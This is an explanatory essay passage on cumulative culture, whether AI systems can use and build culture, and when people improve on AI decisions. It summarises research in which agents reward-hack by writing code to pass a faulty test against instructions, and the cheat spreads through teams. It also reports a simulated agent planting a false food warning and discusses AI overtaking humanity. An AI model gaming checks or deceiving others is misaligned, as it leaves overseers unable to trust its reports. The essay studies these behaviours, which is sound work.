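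Where larger societies do have better tools, Henrich's mechanism may not be the reason. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies also have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can spend their whole working lives on one craft. The reply to Hinton hardly depends on which explanation is right, because under either one a large, connected society can know things that a small, isolated one cannot. Muthukrishna and Henrich also cite modern evidence linking size to innovation, from a study of cities in which a city twice as large produces more than twice as many patents.

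### Experiments on group size

In the laboratory, researchers can control how many people learn from each other. A team led by Derex showed people in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then tracked how well their tools worked. According to Derex and Mesoudi's review, larger groups' tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and larger groups were more likely to keep making both kinds of tool.

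Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that researchers can analyse such data by individual or by group, depending on the question, but must draw their conclusions at the level they analysed. The distinction is important for Henrich's theory because a group with one excellent net-maker and fifteen poor ones has a low average but still has someone worth copying.

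*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes another experiment, in which Muthukrishna and others taught people to edit images and tie complex knots. Some chains had one learner per generation, who could learn from only one person, while others had five, who could each learn from five people. The chains with five learners did markedly better. In a version that began with experts, skill fell faster and further when each learner had fewer people to learn from. Participants mostly copied the most successful person but also borrowed ideas from the next best, and Henrich's equation leaves out this borrowing.

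Derex and Mesoudi count five experiments, from four research groups, in which larger groups did better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the exceptions, an experiment in which 543 students made paper planes. In chains of eight generations, each student examined one, two or four planes from the previous generation, with the same amount of time for each plane, and then built one. Students who saw more planes had better ones available to copy, yet they made less progress. Over the eight generations, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres in the chains where students saw one plane and by 0.22 metres where they saw two, but fell by 0.23 metres where they saw four. Students who worked alone, building eight planes each, improved by 1.38 metres.

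The students with four planes to look at did favour the better fliers, but they copied those designs less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that the extra designs overloaded their working memory, which can hold only about four chunks of information at a time. Unlike most people outside a laboratory, these students could not skip the bad examples. In the experiments where larger groups did well, participants could see who had succeeded and learn only from those people. A larger pool of knowledge therefore helps people if they can find the good parts without studying all of it.

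### What writing and institutions add

In Henrich's equation, a difficult skill survives only while enough people are learning it from one another. Writing and durable objects make its survival less dependent on the number of learners. Henrich and colleagues recount that weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, and that people later began to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. A written method would have been a better guide, because it can list steps that aren't visible in the finished cloth. Printing makes such a record hard to lose, because if one library burns, the copies in other libraries survive.

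Books leave out much practical skill. Schools, apprenticeships and laboratories let learners watch demonstrations and have their mistakes corrected, so less knowledge is lost when it is passed on. They can also teach subjects in an order that makes later ones easier. Muthukrishna and Henrich give the example of discrete mathematics, which may help a student learn programming.

Institutions also correct errors in the knowledge itself. An archer soon finds out that an arrow is bad, but a doctor may believe in a useless treatment for decades, since many patients recover anyway. Clinical trials can expose such a treatment by comparing treated patients with similar untreated ones. Referees look for mistakes before a journal publishes a result, and other laboratories may try to repeat it. These checks are slow and often fail, but they let people rely on findings they could never test themselves.

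Firms and markets let people use knowledge they don't have. The engineers who design an aircraft's engines need to know little about its seats or radar, because the manufacturer employs or pays other people who understand them. A baker can buy flour without knowing how to grow wheat. If a harvest fails on the other side of the world, the price of flour goes up and the baker uses less of it, perhaps without ever hearing about the harvest. Nobody has to pass on everything they know, which would take a long time because speech is slow.

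Institutions can also hinder innovation. A patent rewards an inventor but can also stop other people from building on the invention. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite work on pharmaceutical patents in 92 countries which suggests that protection helps innovation up to a point and stifles it beyond that. They think welfare programmes can help, because people who are protected if they fail are more willing to start businesses and can form ties beyond their own families.

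### The burden of knowledge

A group's knowledge can grow for centuries, but every child is born with none of it. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues argue that childhood became longer as humans evolved because there was more to learn. Brains also grew, but difficult births limited their size.

As a field grows, newcomers have to study longer before they can add to it, or else master a smaller part of it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Suppose a field's knowledge doubles every 20 years while training still takes ten. If students could once learn the whole field in that time, students 60 years later could learn only an eighth of it. In practice the burden grows more slowly, because some old knowledge becomes obsolete and teachers find simpler ways to explain the rest, such as the calculus that Newton and Leibniz invented and schoolchildren now learn.

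Specialists can cover a large field between them, but they have to work in teams and explain things to each other. Narrow training may also mean that people combine ideas less often. Darwin and Wallace each had all the relevant ideas, but a chemist and a geologist who each have half of a solution may never meet, or may not recognise what the other has.

So the first premise of the reply to Hinton, that human groups pool knowledge too, is true. They have done it across continents and over thousands of years, and much of what they learned has remained known after its discoverers died. But each person still has to acquire expertise individually, only as fast as they can learn by talking, reading and practicing.

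## Whether AI systems can use and build culture themselves

Premise 2 of the reply, that human power comes more from pooled knowledge than from individual brains, is reassuring only as long as AI systems can neither use that knowledge nor add to it.

### Levy's argument

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2016) expected machines to become much more intelligent than people this century. But he thought it could take much longer for the fate of humans to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans, because greater intelligence does not necessarily bring greater power.

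He thinks people assume that it does because they have what he calls Martian intuitions, after the film in which a stranded astronaut reasons his way out of one problem after another. Real explorers have done much worse. In 1861 Aboriginal people gave members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia cakes made from the seeds of the nardoo plant. The explorers refused further help from people they considered inferior and gathered nardoo for themselves. They ground it and mixed it with water, as they had seen the Aboriginal people do, but they didn't roast the seed cases first. Their nardoo satisfied their hunger but depleted their vitamin B, and it probably hastened their deaths.

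Levy also cites an experiment in which an adult used a rake to pull in sweets. The adult held the rake tines down, so many of the sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, which worked far better, while children tended to copy the adult. The chimpanzees acted more intelligently, but Levy takes the children's habit as a sign that copying local methods has served people better than working things out from scratch.

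None of this proves that a clever machine needs culture, since, as Levy admits, people outcompete birds without being able to fly. Culture may help people mainly by making up for their weaknesses. A scientist tends to look for evidence for her own theory, but science still works because her rivals look for evidence against it. An AI that searched equally hard for both might not need rivals. But Levy suggests that the bias itself may be useful, because people who want to win an argument may search more thoroughly than people who don't care who wins.

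He then concedes that AI systems could in principle have a culture, and he thinks theirs could become better than the human one, for instance if they tested new practices in simulations and adopted the successful ones. In his view, they would have to keep adding to what people have already written, because the world keeps changing and old solutions stop working. His optimism therefore rests on a different claim, that AI systems would want people around because groups think better when their members differ.

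### Civilisation and the single mind

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made a bolder argument from culture in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion would begin when an AI designed a better AI, which designed a better one still. Chollet thought this could not happen quickly because problem-solving ability lies mostly outside brains, in books, mathematics, computers and other people. He argued that a clever person raised alone in the jungle would be little more than a hairless ape. Civilisation as a whole might build a superhuman AI, he thought, but that AI could not build a better one by itself, just as a single person could not.

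Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main example is the board game Go. Human knowledge of the game is stored in old games and in living masters, and even the most talented person could not reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. The program AlphaGo started from a large collection of recorded games, but less than two years later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, far surpassed every human player without any, after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky saw no reason why a more general system couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning, and he pointed out that human civilisation had no outside teacher either.

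Go is an unusually easy case, though. The rules describe everything that can happen, and a computer can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. Nobody can test a drug's safety that way. Yudkowsky accepts that a system needs some experience of the world but denies that it must need a lot or take a long time to get it. It probably needs very little in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and much more in medicine.

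Yudkowsky also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who planned their moves together on an online forum, led by four chess masters. He takes this to show how poorly people combine their thinking when they have to communicate by speech. He adds that every newborn has to start from scratch "instead of copying and pasting the knowledge", which is close to the argument Hinton would make six years later. Kasparov's win suggests that adding more people at one time gains little. But he had studied the same recorded games as his opponents, so the win is poor evidence about adding more generations.

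Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, puts Chollet's point more carefully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. An AI that was only as clever as a person and had no access to society would be in Alice's position. Grace also warns against comparing one AI with the achievements of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century.

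Grace then applies the usual argument for AI catastrophe to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what is good for people, and they can do things far beyond any individual's ability. Yet most people don't expect corporations to destroy humanity, so the argument about AI must depend on something that corporations lack. The economist Glen Weyl went further in a November 2025 talk, saying that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Nate Soares of MIRI disagrees with both. He replied to Grace that people do not add up to superintelligent corporations, and that if they did, someone would have to give the corporations good values too.

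Whether people add up depends on the work. A carmaker does what no individual could, because thousands of people can each make a part. Other work needs somebody to have an idea that is beyond everyone. Grace gives an example in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Then society can't solve a 10 either, and an AI that can has overtaken all of humanity by being slightly better than its best mathematician. (Mathematicians do sometimes reach a 10 through a series of 9s, but that may take them generations.)

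The comparison is also less reassuring than it looks because corporations consist of people. Employees can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, which Grace lists as one reason corporations might be easier to control. A corporation staffed by AI systems might have nobody who would do these things.

### What models inherit from the written record

Language models train on trillions of words that people wrote, so unlike Alice, they begin with much of what human groups have learned. In the *Science* essay *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call such models "the cultural ratchet made computationally active". The ratchet is the psychologist Michael Tomasello's metaphor for cumulative culture.

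Culture explains human power, as premise 2 states, but AI systems can now use culture too. This is the main answer to Levy and Chollet, and it is a good one for written knowledge, because a single training run gives a model a working knowledge of medicine, law and engineering together.

Much of human culture was never written down. Grace points out that people also learn by picking up habits and customs, and directly from each other. They inherit objects too. A factory's owner benefits from the ideas of the people who built it, even if nobody, including the owner, could put those ideas into words. Written records can mislead. If the explorers had written down the nardoo recipe as they understood it, their readers would have made the same mistake.

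Companies keep their best manufacturing methods secret, and scientists rarely publish failed experiments. Someone who has spent ten years in a laboratory knows which published results are unreliable, and may have told only a few colleagues.

A model also cannot get trust or a position in society by reading. According to Grace, what people can do with society's knowledge depends on whether they have a job, whether others listen to them and what rights they have. A model that has read every surgical textbook still needs a hospital to let it operate on patients. AI systems also cannot own property, and the money from their work goes to their owners.

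Most of these gaps can shrink. Companies give internal documents to the AI models they use, and a model that trains on users' sessions, as Cursor's coding model does, can learn methods that nobody meant to publish. Cameras can record what a craftsman's hands do. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock and at coordinating with each other. Trust is the exception, because people can withhold it however much a model knows. Being able to withhold trust gives people some control over AI, but it is a different advantage from knowing more.

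### Whether AI groups build knowledge of their own

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether AI agents would build a culture. The researchers put 20 agents in a simulated world of 50 by 50 squares, where each had to find food, could have offspring and died after at most 100 steps. A language model with fixed weights chose each agent's actions. An agent remembered only a short text it had written to itself one step earlier, but it could also leave notes on the grid. Other agents could read, edit, carry off or destroy these notes, which could outlast their writers.

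The researchers ran several versions of this world five times each, stopping each run after 3,000 steps or once every agent was dead. Another AI system, Anthropic's Claude, then read the logs and judged how new each note was and which earlier notes it drew on.

| Version of the world | Average steps before the run ended | Average notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
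| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Instructions urge creativity | 108 | 9.6 |

In the standard version, agents built on each other's notes for many generations, and the longest line of descent averaged 175 links. In one run, greetings and offers of help led to a set of rules for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that included other agents' maps of the food. Agents also divided the grid into zones to avoid crowding. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep the others away. When agents could not read notes, the lines of descent stayed short and the groups divided their labour less.

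AI agents can accumulate a body of writing, but it is much less clear whether these agents accumulated useful knowledge. The populations that could not read notes survived the longest, which the researchers attribute to their having less to process. The Inuit needed inherited knowledge to survive, whereas these agents apparently lived longer without their predecessors' advice, though they could still send each other messages. Most notes also received a novelty score of zero, and only about one in 500 in the standard version counted as highly novel. Even that figure may be too high, since one note with the top score read "Hello, I'm alive!" and seems to have scored well because it came first. The agents' wikis and manifestos also probably owed a good deal to the human writing in the model's training data.

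The bank agents that Tablan and colleagues studied are better evidence of useful accumulation, because their notes made them more successful at their work. Those agents found out after each conversation whether they had succeeded. Agents in TerraLingua got no feedback on the quality of a note, except when following its advice led them to starve.

AI groups may also share some weaknesses of human groups. TerraLingua cites an earlier study in which groups of language models innovated most when only some of their members were in contact. Derex and Boyd had found the same with people.

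### How bad habits spread

Agents that learn from each other can also learn to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code just to satisfy that test, and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time.

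Agents in teams could open a file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat had a limited effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents took the label as permission to cheat but also learned a working method from the code, and that a rejection removed only the permission.

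Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. After one round 11% of the others were cheating, and three rounds later 30% were. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share of cheaters stayed at 12%. Early warnings worked best. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

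The habit carried over to the next problem mainly within the same conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on their next problem at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the rate was 39%. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, so the 94% is better evidence about that model than about AI in general.

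Human groups also copy whatever seems to have succeeded, so they make the same mistake when the signs of success are false. AI groups may be able to spread such a mistake much faster because all the copies can read the same file.

### Collective intelligence and collective stupidity

Evans and colleagues are optimistic about groups of AI agents. They argue that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation, without any improvement in individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, but the system he worked in was, in effect, more intelligent than he was.

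In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found something similar inside single models. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often read like a debate between people with different views who questioned and corrected each other, and the team found that this accounted for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to debate, but training that rewards only correct answers makes such exchanges more common.

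The essay predicts that agents will copy themselves when they face a hard problem, give the copies different parts of it and combine the results. It proposes keeping billions of agents in order through institutions with fixed roles, like a court, which works the same way whoever serves as judge or juror. Governments and companies would use their AI systems to audit each other's.

Petter Holme, who studies networks, considers Evans a role model but finds the argument hollow. In a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he points out that groups can also be collectively stupid. Research yields less and less for the effort put into it, which suggests to him that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with group size. He thinks intelligence and stupidity may now cancel out, and AI agents that start from human knowledge may get stuck where people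 are stuck, but he isn't sure and would like researchers to find out before they go ahead. He also distrusts comparisons with human society, because commercial pressure may soon make AI agents quite unlike people, and he distrusts promises from those with a stake in them. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all belong to a Google research team.

Vaid found that agents behaved worse in contact with each other than they had alone, as Holme might expect. But two warnings from honest teammates cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 2 in 80, so the way a group is organised matters a great deal, as Evans and colleagues think.

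The essay also asserts that people will remain part of these societies, but little in its argument requires this. If intelligence comes from the exchange between different points of view, and a single model can supply several of them, a society of AI agents could be intelligent without any human members. The essay supports premise 2 but gives very little support to premise 4.

### Whether AI would need human diversity

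Levy's remaining hope is that such a society would be worse off without people. Groups whose members all think alike tend to become more extreme in their existing beliefs. People bring a variety of cultures and opinions, and Levy suspects that AI systems would find it more efficient to use that variety than to simulate it. This would give them a reason to let people live in conditions good enough for people to carry on their own inquiries. People could keep up by adopting the machines' inventions, as rival groups have always adopted each other's.

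This works only if human mistakes differ usefully from AI mistakes. They probably do differ, but a dissenter helps only if they are right often enough and someone can tell when they are. Variety could also come from mixing AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to cheat where several OpenAI models cheated freely, so a team with models from both companies would have had a useful dissenter without adding a human. Making one model play different characters may work less well. In *TerraLingua*, agents with assigned personalities wrote notes that were no more complex, on average, than those of agents without any. Levy himself concedes that AI systems might simulate diversity better than people could provide it.

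AI systems, or their owners, would also have to care about the benefit. A system whose goal was to discover as much as possible might care, but one whose goal was to run a profitable warehouse would have little use for human dissent about physics. Even a system that valued human dissent would need only enough people to keep improving its answers. That could be a few thousand researchers working on questions the system had chosen, and Levy's argument gives it no reason to look after everyone else.

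## When a person improves on the AI alone

Premise 4, that people with AI do at least as well as AI alone, is easiest to test on a single decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or whether a hotel review is fake. The AI gives an answer, and the person forms their own opinion and decides. The person is free to accept the AI's answer, but this helps only if they can tell when their own is better. A doctor who overrules the AI ten times and is right four times makes more mistakes than the AI would have made alone.

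Complementarity means that a human–AI team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A team without complementarity can still be useful. For example, doctors with an AI may diagnose better than doctors without one. But if the AI alone would do even better, premise 4 is false for that task.

### Two sets of clues

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models such decisions mathematically. In the model, a person has to estimate an unknown number, such as the size of a tumour. The person and the AI each have some clues from a large pool, and each clue is slightly wrong in its own way. Each estimate is the average of the clues it is based on.

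The precision of an estimate is 1 divided by its expected squared error, and it is higher when the estimate is based on more clues. The person's rough idea of the answer before seeing any clues, called the prior, also has a precision. Precisions from separate sources add up. Someone with a prior of precision 1 and clues of precision 4 has a total precision of 5, so their expected squared error is 1/5, or 0.20.

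Overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. An overlap of 0.25 means the person already knows a quarter of the AI's clues. An ideal user would know the overlap and weight the AI's estimate correctly. They would never do worse than they would have without the AI, or worse than the AI alone, because they would defer to it when they had nothing to add.

Amin and colleagues assume that real people are prone to correlation neglect, which means they treat the AI's estimate as if it came from clues entirely separate from their own, and so count the shared clues twice. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. If there is only one signal and it is positive, the chance of disease is 6.5%. Two positive signals based on separate evidence raise it to 83.1%. But if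 the doctor and the AI both reacted to the same shadow on the same scan, the second alarm adds no information and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who ignores the overlap will think it is 83.1%.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which radiologists treated an AI's predictions as independent of their own readings. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average the AI did not improve their performance.

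### A worked example

Let p be the precision of the prior, h that of the person's clues and a that of the AI's, and let s be the overlap. The expected squared errors in the model are:

person alone = 1 / (p + h)

AI alone = 1 / (p + a)

team = 1/T + 2sa/T², where T = p + h + a

The first part of the team's error is the error they would make if the person and the AI had separate clues. The second part is the error added by the overlap between their clues, because the person has less new information than they think and counts some of it twice.

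Suppose p is 1, h is 4 and s is 0.25. A weak AI with a precision of 2 has an error of 1/3 on its own, and the person has an error of 0.20. T is 7 for the team, so its error is 1/7 + 1/49, or about 0.163. The team has a smaller error than either alone, even though the AI is much worse than the person.

Now suppose the AI's precision is 16. A quarter of 16 is 4, so the AI already has every clue the person has. The AI's error is 1/17, or 0.059, when it works alone, and the team's error is 1/21 + 8/441, or 0.066. The person makes the result worse by counting their own clues again.

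| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Team with an ideal user | Team with a real user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.333 | 0.162 | 0.163 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.101 |
| 12 | 0.200 | 0.077 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
| 16 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.066 |

Somewhere between 8 and 12, the AI alone overtakes the real team. This point is the automation threshold, the level of AI ability above which the AI alone does better than the team. Setting the two errors equal and solving for a gives:

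threshold = [h − 2sp + √((h − 2sp)² + 8sh(p + h))] / 4s

With the numbers above, this is 3.5 + √52.25, or about 10.7.

So the AI overtakes the person at a precision of 4 but doesn't overtake the team until 10.7. Between those values, the AI is better than the person and the person still improves on it, as premise 4 requires. At 10.7, the AI has about two thirds of the person's clues. An ideal user would still benefit from the remaining third, as the row for a precision of 12 shows, but the harm from a real user's double counting outweighs the benefit of those clues.

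### How the overlap changes the result

If the overlap is above 0.5, seeing a weak AI's answer can make a person's own answer worse. In the same example with an overlap of 0.75, an AI with a precision of 1 raises the person's error from 0.200 to 0.208, and the AI has to reach a precision of 2.5 before it helps. The automation threshold also falls, from 10.7 to about 4.6. If the overlap is above 0.9, the team is never the best choice. The person does best alone until the AI becomes more precise than they are, and after that the AI does best alone.

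Amin and colleagues argue that overlap changes little as an AI improves if its sources of information stay the same, because a better AI picks up more of the clues people have and more of the ones they lack. Overlap then depends mostly on the field. A radiologist who reads the same image as the AI has a high overlap with it, while a family doctor who has known the patient for years probably has less.

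They conclude that automation is inevitable if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. This follows only if the AI can keep finding new clues. In the example with an overlap of 0.25, suppose all the clues the AI could ever get had a combined precision of 10. The best possible AI would then stay below the threshold of 10.7, and the team would stay ahead indefinitely because more than a third of what the person knew was out of the AI's reach. That could change if someone installed a new sensor or wrote down the person's knowledge.

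People could also raise the threshold by learning to account for the overlap. Amin and colleagues suggest interfaces that separate what is new in an AI's answer from what the user already knows, and AI systems trained to predict what people miss.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

This model assumes that the person knows exactly how accurate the AI is, but real users often don't, especially with a new AI or a new kind of question. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) looked for rules that would guarantee that a user who is unsure of the AI's accuracy does better with the AI than without it, at every level of AI quality the user considers possible.

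A rule like this exists if the AI's forecasts contain some information and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the person's. If they do, the AI has to be more accurate, or the person less accurate, before the person can safely use it. But when the AI is good and the person is a poor forecaster, it also makes sense to leave the person out.

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the errors rise and fall exactly together, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.216 for forecasts of the results of 43 social-science experiments. The ForecastBench correlation is probably high partly because an event that nobody foresaw makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

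They also tried instructing the models to think differently from people, for instance by taking a contrarian view. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative. In that one, contrarian instructions for the social-science forecasts raised the AI's own squared error from 0.029 to 0.035. But combining these contrarian forecasts with the human forecasts gave a slightly better result than combining the AI's ordinary forecasts with them. The AI that is most accurate alone may therefore not be the best one to combine with human forecasts.

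### Experiments before and after generative AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary within an experiment.

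On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Teams beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

One set of experiments gave people the same kind of AI help with different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone were right 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

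This is worse for premise 4 than the worked example. In that example, the team stayed ahead until the AI was more than twice as precise as the person, but in the experiments teams fell behind, on average, whenever the AI was the better partner. In Amin and colleagues' model, that happens only when the overlap is very high. People in the experiments may also have made mistakes that the model leaves out, such as ignoring good advice. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because luck partly determines which partner scores higher in an experiment, and the team then has to beat a score that luck may have raised. That is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54.

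Most of those AI systems were simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely new studies. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. The pattern was the same as for the earlier systems. Human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone.

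Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other results, more than 90% of the total, measure whether AI helps people, not whether people help AI. The extracted data may also contain errors, because the three researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, although a second AI agent checked more.

### Who wins the disagreements

When a person and an AI agree on a yes-or-no question, the team usually gives their shared answer. The team's answers then differ from the AI's only where the person overrules the AI, so the team is more accurate than the AI alone if the person is right in more than half of those cases. Similarly, the team is more accurate than the person alone if the AI is right in more than half of the cases where the person switches to the AI's answer.

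Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved this in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* and applied it to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used simulated AI. The figures are percentages of correct diagnoses.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
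| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77 | 73 | 80 |
| Endoscopy for ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 |
| Capsule endoscopy for inflammation | 78 | 81 | 80 |
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 |
| Endoscopy for bleeding risk | 73 | 83 | 78 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 |

Teams of clinicians and AI did better than either alone in the three studies where clinicians were better than the AI, but did not beat the AI in the four where the AI was better. In the colorectal study, clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. In the knee study, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so overruling the AI was slightly more likely to do harm than good.

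In the four failures, the clinicians seem to have deferred to the AI too little. In each one they kept their first answer in more than two thirds of disagreements, and in the knee study they kept it in 87%. Having to commit to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's may have made them more stubborn. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

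Other doctors have deferred too much to AI. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists' accuracy on mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. They also report an experiment in which GPT-4 barely helped physicians, who scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with it and 74% without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### How much people could add

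Even when people and an AI are about equally accurate, they may be right about different things. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a team could gain from this. The researchers assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Most were about the behaviour of AI systems, such as whether an agent's plan was dangerous or whether a chatbot was lying, and the rest tested reasoning or factual knowledge. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 non-specialists and took the most common of three answers to each question.

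People working without help were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, and on 15.5% the reverse was true. Someone who always knew which to trust would therefore have been right 78.0% of the time, almost 13 points better than Sonnet alone. The researchers deliberately chose datasets on which AI models scored below 70%, so there would be less to gain on tasks where AI is almost always right.

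These results support one of Levy's hopes, that human mistakes would differ usefully from those of AI. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Adding a person to one model therefore offered more room for improvement than adding a second model. On questions the researchers had set aside for testing, someone who always picked the correct answer when either source had it would have been right 78% to 79% of the time with people and one model, and 75% with the two models.

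It was hard to know whether to trust the human or the AI. Shi and colleagues tested automatic rules that chose between their answers, mostly according to how confident each was, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and kind of help. Even when they picked the best-scoring rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the better of the two sources.

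Confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence was higher for the right answer about 73% of the time; chance would give 50%. Agreement among the human raters was a worse guide, at 64%. Some rules raised accuracy on particular tasks, but none did so consistently.

### Help that makes people agree with the AI

Shi and colleagues also tried giving people AI help before they answered. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short supporting argument. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

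Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. People became more accurate on the questions the AI got right, where a team needs them least, but corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with it. On those Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

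The loss could matter a lot when the person's job is to catch dangerous behaviour. In one dataset, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions, although with help they also became better at recognising safe plans.

Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a dataset about lying and 16% in one about human values. They did not know which answer Sonnet preferred. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so most people were checking its work rather than adding their own.

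Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the changes. Some of the losses may also come from poor help. On one set of factual questions, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions, which Sonnet had to write without the web search it could use when it answered alone.

In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found much the same with a wider range of tasks. They gave questions to both OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people, on subjects that included graduate-level science, long texts and lie detection. On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

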